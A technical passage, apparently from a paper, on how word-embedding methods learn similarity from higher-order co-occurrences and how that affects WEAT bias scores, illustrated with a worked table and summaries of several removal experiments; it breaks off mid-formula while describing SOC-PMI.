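Brunet and colleagues' procedure cannot measure the effect of texts that contain none of the test words. But a strong association between "he" and "science" can depend entirely on such texts, as a table small enough to work through by hand shows.

### A worked example

The table has a row for each of eight words and a column for each of eight context words, and every meeting counts as 1. Half of it concerns science:

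| | physicist | engineer | chemist | astronomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| science | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| laboratory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| experiment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The arts half has the same form. "She" appears with "dancer" and "novelist", "art" appears with "painter" and "actor", and "theater" and "gallery" appear with all four occupations. No word in one half appears with a word in the other.

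Each 1 can stand for a two-word text, which makes 24 texts. The measured words are "he", "she", "science" and "art". No text contains two of them, so the count of explicit pairs is zero. Sixteen of the texts, such as "physicist laboratory", contain none of the four words.

"He" and "science" share no context word either, so the cosine between their rows is 0. The same is true of "she" and "art", "he" and "art", and "she" and "science". "He" connects to "science" only through longer chains, called higher-order co-occurrences, such as he – physicist – laboratory – chemist – science.

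Truncated SVD, which keeps only the strongest patterns in a table, turns this chain into a similarity. The science half contains two patterns. One gives all four columns the same weight, so it reflects how often a word meets scientists of any kind. The other contrasts "physicist" and "engineer" with "chemist" and "astronomer". Each word has a coordinate for each pattern:

| | Scientists in general | Physicist and engineer versus chemist and astronomer |
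|---|---|---|
| he | 1 | 1 |
| science | 1 | −1 |
| laboratory | 2 | 0 |
| experiment | 2 | 0 |

With both coordinates, the cosine between "he" and "science" is still 0, because their agreement on the first pattern cancels their disagreement on the second.

A pattern's strength is its singular value, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. This is √(1 + 1 + 4 + 4) = √10 for the general pattern and √(1 + 1) = √2 for the contrast. The arts half has the same two values, so the whole table's singular values are √10, √10, √2 and √2.

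A two-dimensional embedding keeps the two patterns of strength √10 and drops the contrasts. "He" and "science" now have identical vectors, with a cosine of 1, and so do "she" and "art". The cosines for "he" and "art" and for "she" and "science" stay at 0. The compressed table also has a value of 0.5 in the cell for "he" and "chemist", although the two words never appear together.

With "science" and "art" as targets and "he" and "she" as attributes, the two differences in cosine are 1 and −1. The WEAT effect size is therefore 2/√2, or about 1.41. In the full table, the effect size is undefined because every cosine is 0, which makes the standard deviation 0.

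The value of 1.41 shows only the direction of the association. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that with one word in each set, the effect size is always at its positive or negative maximum, however small the cosines are. Their maximum is 2 rather than 1.41 because they use the population standard deviation. The cosines are a better guide to the size of the association, and here they differ by 1.

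Deleting the 16 texts that contain no measured word removes the rows for "laboratory", "experiment", "theater" and "gallery" from the table. The four remaining rows do not overlap, and all four singular values are √2. A two-dimensional copy that merges "he" with "art" is now exactly as close to the table as one that merges "he" with "science".

With n linking words like "laboratory" in each half, the two kinds of pattern have the singular values

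$$\sigma_{\text{general}}=\sqrt{2+4n},\qquad \sigma_{\text{contrast}}=\sqrt{2}$$

One linking word in each half is enough to break the tie, and each further one widens the gap.

The linking words also determine the direction of the association. Suppose "laboratory" and "experiment" appeared with "dancer", "novelist", "chemist" and "astronomer", while "theater" and "gallery" appeared with the other four context words. "Science" would then merge with "she" and "art" with "he", giving an effect size of −1.41, even though no text containing a measured word had changed.

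The result also holds when PPMI values replace the raw counts. The singular values are then 2.77 for the general patterns and 1.96 for the contrasts. This gap is narrower than with raw counts, but "he" and "science" still merge in two dimensions.

### A simulation with artificial words

Schlechtweg and colleagues tested the same kind of chain on a much larger scale, with invented words whose connections they could control. They made three groups of ten target words:

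- In the first group, the target words drew on the same context words, but each context word had separate contexts of its own.
- In the second group, the target words had different context words, but those context words shared their contexts. This is the structure that connects "he" and "science" in the worked example.
- In the third group, the target words had nothing in common at either step.

Schlechtweg and colleagues drew context words 1,000 times for each target word, then 1,000 times for each of those context words. They entered every pair in both directions, which gave about 20 million word pairs per group. They shuffled all the pairs together and trained three kinds of vectors on them: PPMI rows, a truncated SVD of the PPMI table, and skip-gram. The SVD and skip-gram vectors had 300 dimensions. They then measured the average cosine distance between target words in the same group.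 Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so it is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

| What the target words share | PPMI | SVD | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context words | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Only the contexts of their context words | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.79 |

No two words in the second group shared a context word. Their PPMI rows did not distinguish them from unconnected words, but SVD and skip-gram gave them vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction.

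Surprisingly, SVD and skip-gram rated these words as more similar than words that shared context words. Schlechtweg and colleagues suspected that the words with shared context words scored lower because those context words were unlike one another. To check, they made a new version in which the target words shared context words and the context words also shared contexts. The distances fell to 0.0 for SVD and skip-gram but stayed about the same for PPMI, at 0.56. The researchers concluded that the two compressed methods respond more to whether context words are similar than to whether they are the same.

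The skip-gram figure of 0.79 means that unconnected words had an average cosine of 0.21. A positive cosine between two skip-gram vectors therefore does not prove that the words are linked, directly or indirectly. WEAT subtracts one cosine from another, so a background level equal for all words would cancel out.

According to Schlechtweg and colleagues, Kontostathis and Pottenger proved in 2006 that nonzero values in a word-by-word table truncated by SVD are tied to chains of co-occurrence in the full table. They also found that word pairs linked by more chains tended to have larger values.

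### From artificial words to real text

The simulation shows that SVD and skip-gram can pick up higher-order links when no other link exists, but it does not measure how much those links contribute to similarity in real text. In any large newspaper corpus, "he" and "science" appear near each other and also share thousands of neighboring words, so their cosine similarity reflects direct co-occurrence and shared neighbors as well as higher-order links.

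Links in real text are also much less tidy. In the second group, the context words all drew on a single set of contexts, and nothing connected them to the other groups. In a newspaper, "laboratory" appears near some chemists and not others, and "physicist" appears near "she" as well as "he". Some chains pull "science" toward "he" and others toward "she", and WEAT measures only the difference. So a method can be very sensitive to higher-order links even if their net effect on a gender score is small.

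In a second experiment, Schlechtweg and colleagues tested the idea indirectly on real text. If SVD and skip-gram already use information about the contexts of context words, adding it explicitly should not help them, but it should help PPMI. They took a million random sentences, or about 10 million words, from ukWaC, a collection of English web pages, and extracted 57 million pairs of words that appeared within five words of each other. For each word below a certain frequency, they then added up the contexts of its context words, drew new context words at random from the result, and added the new pairs to the data as if the words had appeared together. Depending on the frequency limit, this added between 22 million and 218 million pairs.

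They scored the vectors by how well their cosines matched human ratings of word similarity in a standard test, WordSim353. On the original pairs, the correlation was 0.51 for SVD, 0.43 for skip-gram and 0.41 for PPMI. Adding pairs raised the correlation only for PPMI, and only at the middle frequency limit.

This fits the prediction only in part. Redundant information should barely change the scores, but the scores for SVD and skip-gram always fell, by up to 0.17 for SVD. PPMI also did much worse when the additions included frequent words. Random draws bring in many barely related pairs, and at the highest limit they outnumbered the real pairs by almost four to one. This noise could explain why SVD and skip-gram did not improve, whether or not they already had the information.

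SVD's lead on the original pairs may be more informative. Schlechtweg and colleagues note that SVD does not have this advantage on larger corpora, and suggest that it makes better use of sparse data. If so, indirect links should matter most where there is little direct evidence. The paper does not establish how much of the lead comes from these links.

The study also did not include GloVe, the method that Brunet and colleagues used on New York Times text. Any argument for higher-order links in GloVe has to start with how GloVe treats pairs of words that never appear together.

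### Pairs that never meet in skip-gram and GloVe

In skip-gram, the similarity spreads through the context vectors. In the worked example, the context vectors of "physicist" and "chemist" both have to match the word vectors of "laboratory" and "experiment", so training makes them similar. The word vector of "he" has to match the context vector of "physicist", and the word vector of "science" has to match that of "chemist". Because those two context vectors are similar, the word vectors of "he" and "science" become similar too. Schlechtweg and colleagues offer this explanation for their result, but they say only that the architecture makes it possible and do not prove it.

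Negative sampling counteracts this similarity by pushing "he" away from words that never appear near it, such as "chemist". But training cannot separate "he" from "chemist" and keep "he" close to "physicist" without also separating "physicist" from "chemist". Separating those two would make their vectors fit "laboratory" and "experiment" less well, unless a spare dimension can encode the difference. With few dimensions, the vectors lose some accuracy on "he" and "chemist", which never appear together, because this lets them better fit the many pairs that do.

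GloVe's loss leaves out pairs of words that never appear together. Shazeer, Doherty and colleagues (2016) point out in *Swivel* that GloVe therefore incurs no penalty for placing two such words close together.

A simplified version of GloVe shows how other pairs determine the prediction for two words that never appear together. In this version, each word has a single number instead of a vector, there are no constants, and the product of two words' numbers predicts the logarithm of their count. If these logarithms are 2 for he–physicist, 4 for laboratory–physicist and 4 for laboratory–chemist, then "physicist" and "chemist" must have the same number, because each gives 4 when multiplied by the number for "laboratory". The prediction for he–chemist is therefore 2, the same as for he–physicist. This corresponds to a count of about 7, although "he" and "chemist" never appear together. Training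 doesn't correct the prediction because the loss leaves out pairs with a count of zero.

With more dimensions than the counts require, the cells that GloVe trains on no longer fully determine the missing one, which also depends on the random starting vectors. GloVe also needs counts that differ. It would learn nothing from the worked example, where every nonzero count is 1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and vectors of zeros would fit perfectly.

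Shazeer and colleagues designed their method, Swivel, to use word pairs that never appear together as evidence. For each of these pairs, Swivel calculates the PMI as if the two words had appeared together once and penalizes the model only for predicting a higher value.

This limit is stricter for common words. In a co-occurrence table with a total of a million, two words with totals of 10,000 each would co-occur about 100 times by chance. If they never do, Swivel sets the limit at log 0.01, or about −4.6, which pushes their vectors apart. Two words with totals of 100 each would co-occur only 0.01 times by chance, so it means very little if they never do. Their limit is about +4.6, which hardly constrains the vectors.

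Shazeer and colleagues compared the methods on 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and news articles. On a similarity test for rare words, the correlation with human ratings was 0.483 for Swivel, 0.467 for skip-gram and 0.386 for GloVe. GloVe isn't worse at everything, since it did better than skip-gram on one of the two analogy tests. The results suggest that its vectors for rare words are worse because nothing in its training pushes apart words that never appear together. This matters for WEAT because a rare test word such as "hers" has many empty cells, and GloVe determines its vector from only its few nonzero cells and the vectors of other words.

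### What low-dimensional training keeps

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with enough dimensions, skip-gram's dot products at the optimum equal PMI minus a constant. Each dot product then depends only on how often the two words appear together, relative to their individual frequencies. This requires about as many dimensions as the table of PMI values has independent rows. Practical embeddings have far fewer, so higher-order links can also affect their dot products.

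Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what training finds instead. They replaced the skip-gram loss with a simpler formula that is nearly equal to it when the vectors are small, gave each word the same vector in both roles, and chose weights so that all pairs count equally. Training then amounts to finding the vectors whose dot products come closest, in squared error, to a table with the entries

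$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}$$

P_ij is the share of all co-occurrences that involve words i and j, and P_i P_j is the share expected by chance. The entry is 0 when the two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, and it approaches 2 when they co-occur far more often. If they never co-occur, the entry is exactly −2, whereas PMI would be minus infinity.

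The best d-dimensional vectors consist of the d strongest patterns in this table. Karkada and colleagues also showed that training from small starting values learns the patterns one after another. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, so broad patterns that many words share come first. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

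In the worked example, "he" and "science" still merge when the table uses M* values, which penalize missing pairs. He–physicist gets 1.2, laboratory–physicist gets 0.67 and every empty cell gets −2. In the full table, "he" is equally close to "science" and "art", with a cosine of 0.24 for each. A truncated SVD with two dimensions again gives "he" and "science" identical vectors, with a cosine of 1, while the cosine between "he" and "art" is 0.38.

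The simplified method closely resembles the real one. Karkada and colleagues trained both on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. Skip-gram solved 68.0 percent of a standard set of analogies, and the simplified version 65.1 percent. Truncating the M* table directly gave 66.3 percent, compared with 50.6 percent for PPMI and 8.4 percent for PMI, whose minus-infinity entries have to be replaced with an arbitrary value. The first patterns both trained methods learned corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia.

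The theory applies less widely than these figures might suggest. It requires each word to have a single vector as both target and context word, while standard skip-gram has two, and Karkada and colleagues made no comparison with GloVe. Analogy scores also do not measure indirect links. But the theory does identify the number of dimensions as the deciding factor. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) builds on the same result and describes each added dimension as bringing in a finer pattern. With as many dimensions as words, the dot product of two word vectors would reproduce their entry in M*, so it would reflect only their direct co-occurrence. The New York Times embedding is far from that limit, with 200 dimensions for 213,687 words.

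### Erasing direct counts from Wikipedia

Two further studies tested the theory on real word counts by deleting direct links and keeping indirect ones, the reverse of the deletion in the worked example. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) used the names of the months. In word embeddings, these names lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, and months that are close in the year appear together more often in text. The embedding might learn the circle from these co-occurrences.

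In the M* table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, researchers erased every cell that pairs one month with another. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months (excluding "May", which the analysis left out) in a circle in the right order. The dot products between the months also came close to the erased values. The information had to come from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August".

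To check this, they built much smaller tables from the months and a few other words, again without the month–month cells. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it, which shows that extra words help only if their own co-occurrences follow the seasons.

The explanation is the same as for "laboratory" and "experiment", on a larger scale. The strength of the seasonal patterns grows in proportion to N, the number of words in the vocabulary that vary with the seasons. Erasing the cells between the twelve months removes at most 144 values, however large N is. With enough seasonal words, erasing those cells hardly changes the strongest patterns, which determine the vectors.

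Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, made a similar argument for analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". In their model, every word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as male or female and royal or not, and each attribute independently affects which other words the word appears with. They set the table's cells to zero for all pairs of words that differ in only one attribute, such as king–queen and man–woman. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and the strongest patterns have a strength on the order of 256. Deleting the pairs changes the table by an amount on the order of √256, or 16, so the strongest patterns hardly change.

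Erasing the matching pairs from Wikipedia counts, where the assumptions hold only roughly, reduced analogy accuracy only slightly. The analogies failed at very high dimensions because the additional patterns were mostly noise from the erased cells. Korchinski and colleagues say their model greatly simplifies real word statistics and leaves out, for example, words with several meanings, such as "bank".

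Gender plausibly works like the seasons, since names, pronouns, family words and job titles differ in how often they appear near mentions of men and women. But neither experiment tests the association between gender and science. Korchinski and colleagues erased cells that join a male word to its female counterpart, whereas WEAT compares gendered words with science and arts words. The experiment with the months is closer, because it erased every direct count among the words whose positions it measured. An equivalent test for WEAT would put chance values in the 512 cells that join a target word to an attribute word, compress the table again and measure how much of the score remains.

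## Learning about words from passages that do not contain them

The experiments with months and analogies erased counts from a finished table. Other researchers have changed the text instead, by adding or removing passages that do not contain the words they measure. Three experiments of this kind used natural text, and their results conflict. The experiments deal with synonyms, word associations and categories such as drinks and tools, not gender, so they can show whether such passages affect similarity, but not how much they affect a gender score.

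### An encyclopedia and a synonym test

The question came from psychology. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, wanted to explain how schoolchildren learn 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly from reading. Children read about 50 paragraphs a day. When researchers tested them before and after reading, about one word per 20 paragraphs went from wrong to right, or only 2.5 words a day. Those studies tested words that appeared in the text. Landauer and Dumais suspected that reading also improves a child's knowledge of words that do not appear in it.

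They used LSA as a stand-in for the child. They took 30,473 articles from an encyclopedia for young students, cut each to its first 2,000 characters, and counted how often each of 60,768 words appeared in each passage. Truncated SVD then reduced each word's row of counts to about 300 numbers.

They tested the vectors on 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. *Corpus specificity in LSA and word2vec* (Altszyler, Sigman and Fernández Slezak, 2018), which later reused the test, gives an example in which the choices for the word closest to "enormously" are "tremendously", "appropriately", "uniquely" and "decidedly". The program picks the option whose vector has the highest cosine with the vector of the given word. It got 64.4 percent right, almost the same as the 64.5 percent average for college applicants from non-English-speaking countries.

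A comparison with the uncompressed table suggests that direct co-occurrence was not enough. This table has a column for each passage rather than for each neighboring word, so two rows overlap only if the two words appear in the same passage, and the cosine between them reflects direct co-occurrence alone. After correction for guessing, uncompressed rows scored 16 percent, and rows with 300 dimensions scored 52.5 percent. But part of the gain may come from removing noise, and the comparison does not show which passages the useful information came from.

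To find out, Landauer and Dumais controlled how many passages contained each tested word. For example, they replaced "enormously" with a nonsense word in some of the passages that contained it, then asked the program for a synonym of the nonsense word. The nonsense words appeared in an average of 2 to 22 passages, depending on the condition. They also varied the corpus size from 2,500 to 30,473 passages by adding passages without any test words.

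Their measure, z, is the cosine of the right option minus the average cosine of the three wrong ones, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong ones. A z of 0.89 corresponds to about 52 percent right answers. Like the WEAT effect size, it does not show how large the cosines are. This formula fitted the results well (r = 0.98):

$$z=0.128\;\log_{10}(0.076\,T)\;\log_{10}(31.91\,S)$$

T is the total number of passages and S is the number that contain the word. The formula gives these values:

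| Passages in the corpus | Word appears in 2 | Word appears in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 25,000 | 0.76 | 1.18 |

When a word appears in only two passages, making the corpus ten times as large raises z by 0.23, even though none of the added passages contains the word. In the larger corpus, increasing the number of passages that contain the word tenfold raises z by 0.42.

The formula multiplies the two logarithms, so extra passages without the word help more when the word is more common. They add 0.36 for a word that appears in 20 passages. This is plausible, since passages without the word can affect its vector only through the words it appears with elsewhere, and a rare word has few of those.

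### Why three quarters of the gain was indirect

Landauer and Dumais then applied the formula to a simulated seventh grader (about age 12) who had read 3.8 million words, equivalent to 25,000 passages. For every word in the language, they estimated how much reading one more paragraph would raise the chance of a right answer on a synonym test.

Each word in the paragraph added 0.0007 words to the child's vocabulary. A paragraph has about 70 words, so this direct effect comes to 0.05 words, which matches the one word per 20 paragraphs in the studies of children. The paragraph added another 0.15 words through its effect on words it did not contain, for a total of 0.20 words per paragraph, or ten words a day. Landauer and Dumais concluded that about three quarters of LSA's knowledge of words came from text that did not contain them.

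That share depends on adding up gains across the whole vocabulary. For a word that has appeared in 2 of 25,000 passages, the formula gives a rise in z of 0.074 if the next passage contains the word and about 0.000004 if it does not. The direct gain is about 18,000 times as large, but the indirect total is still larger because a paragraph contains a few dozen different words and leaves out tens of thousands.

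We therefore can't apply the three-quarters figure to a bias test such as WEAT, which measures a short, fixed list of words. Better vectors for other words don't count toward its score. But a large corpus contains many documents without a given pair of words, and their tiny effects on that pair can add up, as they did in the table.

The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula. Landauer and Dumais fitted it to 80 test words that appeared in 2 to 22 passages on average, then applied it to the entire vocabulary, from words the child had never seen to the most common ones. The passages averaged 151 words, longer than a typical paragraph, but this seems to matter less because z hardly changed when they divided the text into pieces of 73 words.

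Altszyler and colleagues raise a different objection, to the use of nonsense words. If a nonsense word replaces "enormously" in two passages, "enormously" stays in every other passage where it appears. Those passages count as text without the tested nonsense word, but they contain its exact synonym in its usual contexts. Landauer and Dumais also replaced the answer options with nonsense words when they cut down the corpus, so some passages that counted as free of test words had originally contained one. LSA may therefore have had more help from these passages than it would get from text about something else.

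### Rerunning LSA after every paragraph

In *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarity*, Lemaire and Denhière (2008) tracked cosines instead of test scores, which brings their experiment closer to a measurement of bias. They used French texts for children, including stories, schoolbooks, an encyclopedia and children's own writing. They followed 28 pairs of words that children had associated in an earlier study, such as *acheter* (buy) and *magasin* (shop).

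They started with 2,000 paragraphs, added the next one in the corpus, ran LSA again and recorded how much each pair's cosine had changed. They repeated this for 11,637 paragraphs. If a pair's cosine went from 0.134 to 0.157, they credited the 0.023 increase to the kind of paragraph they had just added. They sorted paragraphs into five kinds: those with both words, those with only the first, those with only the second, and two kinds with neither. A paragraph with neither word counted as second-order if it contained at least three words that had each already appeared with both words of the pair, and as third-order or higher otherwise.

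The changes for each kind of paragraph add up as follows. The average covers all 28 pairs, and totals can differ from the sums by 0.01 because of rounding.

| The added paragraph contains | Average | flour – cake | cloud – sky | bee – honey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | +0.34 | 0.00 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Only the first word | −0.15 | +0.09 | −0.45 | −0.04 |
| Only the second word | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.32 | −0.27 |
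| Neither, but at least three linking words | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Neither, and fewer than three linking words | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.49 | −0.03 |
| Total change | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.35 |

The cosine similarity of "flour" and "cake" rose by 0.15 even though the two words never appeared in the same paragraph. Most of the increase came from paragraphs that contained neither word. "Cloud" and "sky" did appear together, but paragraphs with at least one of the two words lowered their cosine by a total of 0.49. It rose overall only because paragraphs with neither word added 0.60. For 22 of the 28 pairs, the total change from paragraphs with neither word was positive.

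Indirect evidence can also make two words less similar. Direct co-occurrence did not raise the cosine between "bee" and "honey", which fell by 0.35, mainly because of paragraphs that contained "honey" but not "bee". Paragraphs with only one word of a pair usually lowered the pair's cosine, because they tend to give that word contexts that the other lacks. Their total effect was negative in 48 of 56 cases, with two cases for each pair, one for each word appearing alone. The paragraphs with "flour" but not "cake" are an exception, perhaps because they were about baking. An article that places "he" near "astronomer" without using "science" would be a similar exception for "he" and "science".

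On average, direct co-occurrence raised the cosine by 0.34, but the net increase was only 0.13. Lemaire and Denhière concluded that co-occurrence frequency overestimates similarity. An explicit-pair count has the same weakness, because it includes the texts that raise two words' similarity but omits the many that lower it.

### What the five categories leave open

The individual figures are less certain than they look, because the effect of a paragraph depends on what came before it. The first paragraph that contains both "buy" and "shop" may change their cosine a lot, while the hundredth may hardly matter. A paragraph's category also depends on the order. A paragraph about prices might count as third-order if it comes early, when too few of its linking words are known, but as second-order if it comes later. Averaging over many random orders would solve this problem, but a single order took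 three weeks on the computers of the time and covered less than a quarter of the corpus.

The average of +0.09 for third-order and higher links is the least reliable. Lemaire and Denhière put every remaining paragraph into this category, reasoning that a paragraph unrelated to both words does not change their similarity. In LSA it may, because, as Landauer and Dumais point out, changing any cell of the original table usually changes every number in every compressed vector. Some of the 0.09 could therefore come from paragraphs that do not link the two words.

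Also, all 28 pairs in the experiment were associations, so we do not know whether the cosine of an unrelated pair, such as "flour" and "cloud", would have risen too. Keeping the number of dimensions fixed as paragraphs were added could produce such a general rise. The 400 dimensions could hold a fifth of all the patterns that the initial 2,000 paragraphs could contain, but only 3 percent once there were 13,637 paragraphs. Heavier compression makes words share more of their patterns, which can raise cosines even between words with little in common.

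### Removing only the documents without test words

Altszyler and colleagues started with a full corpus and removed documents that contained none of the test words. This keeps every direct co-occurrence of the test words and requires no nonsense words. For comparison, they also removed documents at random, which takes away direct co-occurrences as well.

Their corpus, TASA, consists of more than 37,000 educational texts for American schools. Most documents contain at least one common test word, so the researchers kept only the rarest test items to have enough documents without test words to remove. These items were 20 of the 80 TOEFL questions and 10 of 53 categories with ten words each.

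They scored the categories with the silhouette coefficient:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here a is a word's average cosine distance from the other words in its category, and b is its average distance from the words in the nearest other category. If "tea" has an average distance of 0.6 from other drinks and 0.8 from the nearest other category, its score is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A negative score means the word is closer to another category than to its own.

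Altszyler and colleagues repeated each removal ten times and trained LSA and skip-gram with many different numbers of dimensions. They then compared the best result for each size of corpus. Random removal made both methods worse on both tests. Removing only documents without test words had different effects:

| Method | Categories | Synonym questions |
|---|---|---|
| LSA, best number of dimensions | better | no significant change |
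| Skip-gram, best number of dimensions | worse | slightly worse, not significant (p = 0.31) |

The documents without test words thus did not improve LSA's results, and on the category test LSA did better without those documents. This contradicts Landauer and Dumais's finding that such text accounts for most of what LSA learns.

Altszyler and colleagues attribute the conflict to the number of dimensions. On the category test, LSA worked best with 100 dimensions for the full corpus but with 20 after they removed all documents without test words. When they kept 100 dimensions throughout, removing those documents lowered the score by 55 percent. Anyone who tried only 100 dimensions would conclude that LSA learns a great deal from such documents. According to Altszyler and colleagues, the two earlier studies made this mistake because they did not adjust the number of dimensions as the corpus grew.

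The details are somewhat uncertain because the reported results are inconsistent. In an appendix to their preprint, Altszyler, Sigman and Fernández Slezak (2017) list 100 dimensions among the settings where removal improved the score, although their main text gives the 55 percent drop. The later version leaves 50 and 100 dimensions off that list. In both versions, removal improved the score with 5 to 20 dimensions and lowered it with 300.

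Competition between topics for dimensions would explain these results. In the full corpus, many of the 100 strongest patterns, each of which takes up one dimension, concern subjects unrelated to the test, so only some dimensions are left to describe the test words. Without the unrelated documents, all 100 dimensions describe the remaining subjects, including a lot of noise. Cutting the number to 20 removes that noise. On this account, the unrelated documents helped at 100 dimensions mainly by using up dimensions, not by supplying information about the test words.

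More text on other subjects does not always help in practice either. Denhière, Lemaire and colleagues (2008) compared LSA cosines with the associations of nine-year-olds in *A semantic space for modeling children's semantic memory*. The correlation was 0.39 for 3.2 million words of texts for children, and 0.24 to 0.31 for newspaper corpora of 19 to 25 million words. The newspapers also differed in style and vocabulary, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of unrelated documents.

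### Better vectors and changed vectors

The dispute is about whether documents that don't contain a word improve its vector. For a bias score, it matters only whether they change the vector. The 55 percent drop is evidence that they do, because documents that contained none of the test words had a large effect on the cosines between those words. People who compare bias scores before and after removing text normally keep the number of dimensions fixed, as Brunet and colleagues did, so their scores could change in the same way.

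However, a change in the cosine between two words does not prove that the removed documents linked them. If topics compete for dimensions, removing a thousand recipes could change the similarity of "he" and "science" even if no chain of words in the recipes connects the two. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to remove documents that contain likely linking words, compare the result with removing the same number of documents that lack them, and repeat the comparison at several numbers of dimensions.

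The results for skip-gram are more direct evidence that a model can learn about words from passages that do not contain them. When Altszyler and colleagues removed documents without test words, skip-gram's category score fell at almost every number of dimensions, and reducing the dimensions did not make up for the loss. Since they kept every document with a test word, the lost information must have come from the other documents. They conclude that skip-gram uses higher-order co-occurrences. Another possible, more general explanation is that skip-gram learns worse vectors for ordinary words when it has less text, and these affect the vectors of the test words that appear near them.

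The evidence from synonyms is weak. Chance could easily have produced the small decline on the synonym test (p = 0.31), although Altszyler and colleagues write in their introduction that removal made word2vec worse in all cases. The test has only 20 questions, so each answer changes the score by five percentage points, and the test could also have missed a real effect.

SVD itself is unlikely to explain the difference between skip-gram and LSA. In Schlechtweg and colleagues' artificial text, truncated SVD picked up longer chains, as skip-gram did. But their SVD compressed a table of words by neighboring words, while LSA compresses a table of words by documents, where every unrelated document adds its own column.

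Altszyler and colleagues also did not repeat the original experiment exactly. They say that Landauer and Dumais used the TASA corpus, but the original text came from the encyclopedia. Altszyler and colleagues also used only the 20 questions with the rarest words. Landauer and Dumais's formula predicts smaller indirect gains for rare words, so this choice may have made indirect learning in LSA harder to detect.

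### Removing the words that link colors and adjectives

A later experiment tested particular links instead of whole documents. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan studied associations such as "red is hot" and "blue is cold", which people blind from birth largely share with sighted people. They trained fastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words, on American fiction. They placed "blue" on the scale from cold to hot by subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" and taking the cosine between the result and the vector for "blue". The gender axis in the New York Times study is the same kind of scale.

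These cosines predicted how people rated nine colors on 17 scales, with a standardized coefficient of 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) also finds such associations in the statistics of language.

Van Paridon and Lupyan then removed different sets of sentences and trained the embedding again:

| Sentences removed | Share of corpus | Effect on the predictions |
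|---|---|---|
| Those with both a color word and a word from a scale | 1% | no meaningful change |
| Those with a close neighbor of a color or scale word | 80% | weaker |
| Those with a word that people say links a color and an adjective | 31% | much weaker |

For the last set, they had asked 100 students to name a word that goes with both a color and an adjective, such as "ice" for "blue" and "cold". Removing the 31 percent of the corpus that involved just 242 linking words weakened the predictions substantially. The loss of text cannot be the whole reason, because removing 80 percent of the corpus weakened them less.

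In this experiment, a count of explicit pairs would have included only the sentences in the first row, which turned out to be unnecessary. But the experiment does not isolate texts that contain none of the measured words. Sentences with "ice" may well contain "cold" too, so removing them also removed many sentences with one of the two measured words.

Sentences of that kind seem to matter most. In another experiment, van Paridon and Lupyan changed the word2vec program so that it recorded the position of each color after every training sentence. They ranked the sentences by how far each one moved "blue" toward its final position between "hot" and "cold". All of the top 1,000 contained "blue", "hot" or "cold", but only a few contained more than one. One of these top sentences describes cold seaside air that smells of fish and pine, without mentioning the color blue.

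The ranking cannot show how much sentences with none of the three words contribute. A sentence about ice on the sea changes the vectors of "ice" and "sea" immediately, but it affects "blue" only later, when "blue" appears near one of them. The program attributes the change in "blue" to the later sentence. To measure the full effect of texts without the measured words, researchers have to remove those texts and retrain the embedding, as Altszyler and colleagues did.

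## Splitting ten association tests into direct and indirect parts

The experiments that removed text measured synonyms, categories and colors rather than gender. Apsel and Jones removed no text. They reran the ten original WEAT tests of Caliskan and colleagues, three of which concern gender, and measured the associations once from direct co-occurrence and once from shared neighbors.

Their text was a sample of C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. They reduced words to their dictionary forms and removed punctuation, numbers and stop words, which are very common words such as "the". This left about 67.2 million tokens. They counted two words as co-occurring if they were within five words of each other. The window seems to apply after these removals, so the two words could be further apart in the original text.

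For the direct score, Apsel and Jones replaced each cosine in the WEAT formula with the PPMI of the two words, so two words that never occur together get a 0. This makes the score a count of explicit pairs, corrected for word frequency. Brunet and colleagues also calculated a WEAT score from PPMI, but they compared whole rows of the PPMI matrix rather than using single cells, so their score also reflects shared neighbors.

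The second-order score used SOC-PMI instead of the cosine. *Second Order Co-occurrence PMI for Determining the Semantic Similarity of Words* (Islam and Inkpen, 2006) introduced this measure for finding synonyms.

### How SOC-PMI works

SOC-PMI compares two words by the neighbors that are most typical of each:

1. For each word, rank its neighbors by PMI and keep the top ones, as long as their PMI is positive.
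2. Find the neighbors that are on both lists.
3. Take the PMI of each shared neighbor with the second word, raise it to a power γ, add up the results and divide by the length of the first word's list.
4. Do the same with the words in reverse and add the two numbers.

As a formula, with X₁ and X₂ as the two lists and β₁ and β₂ as their lengths, this is

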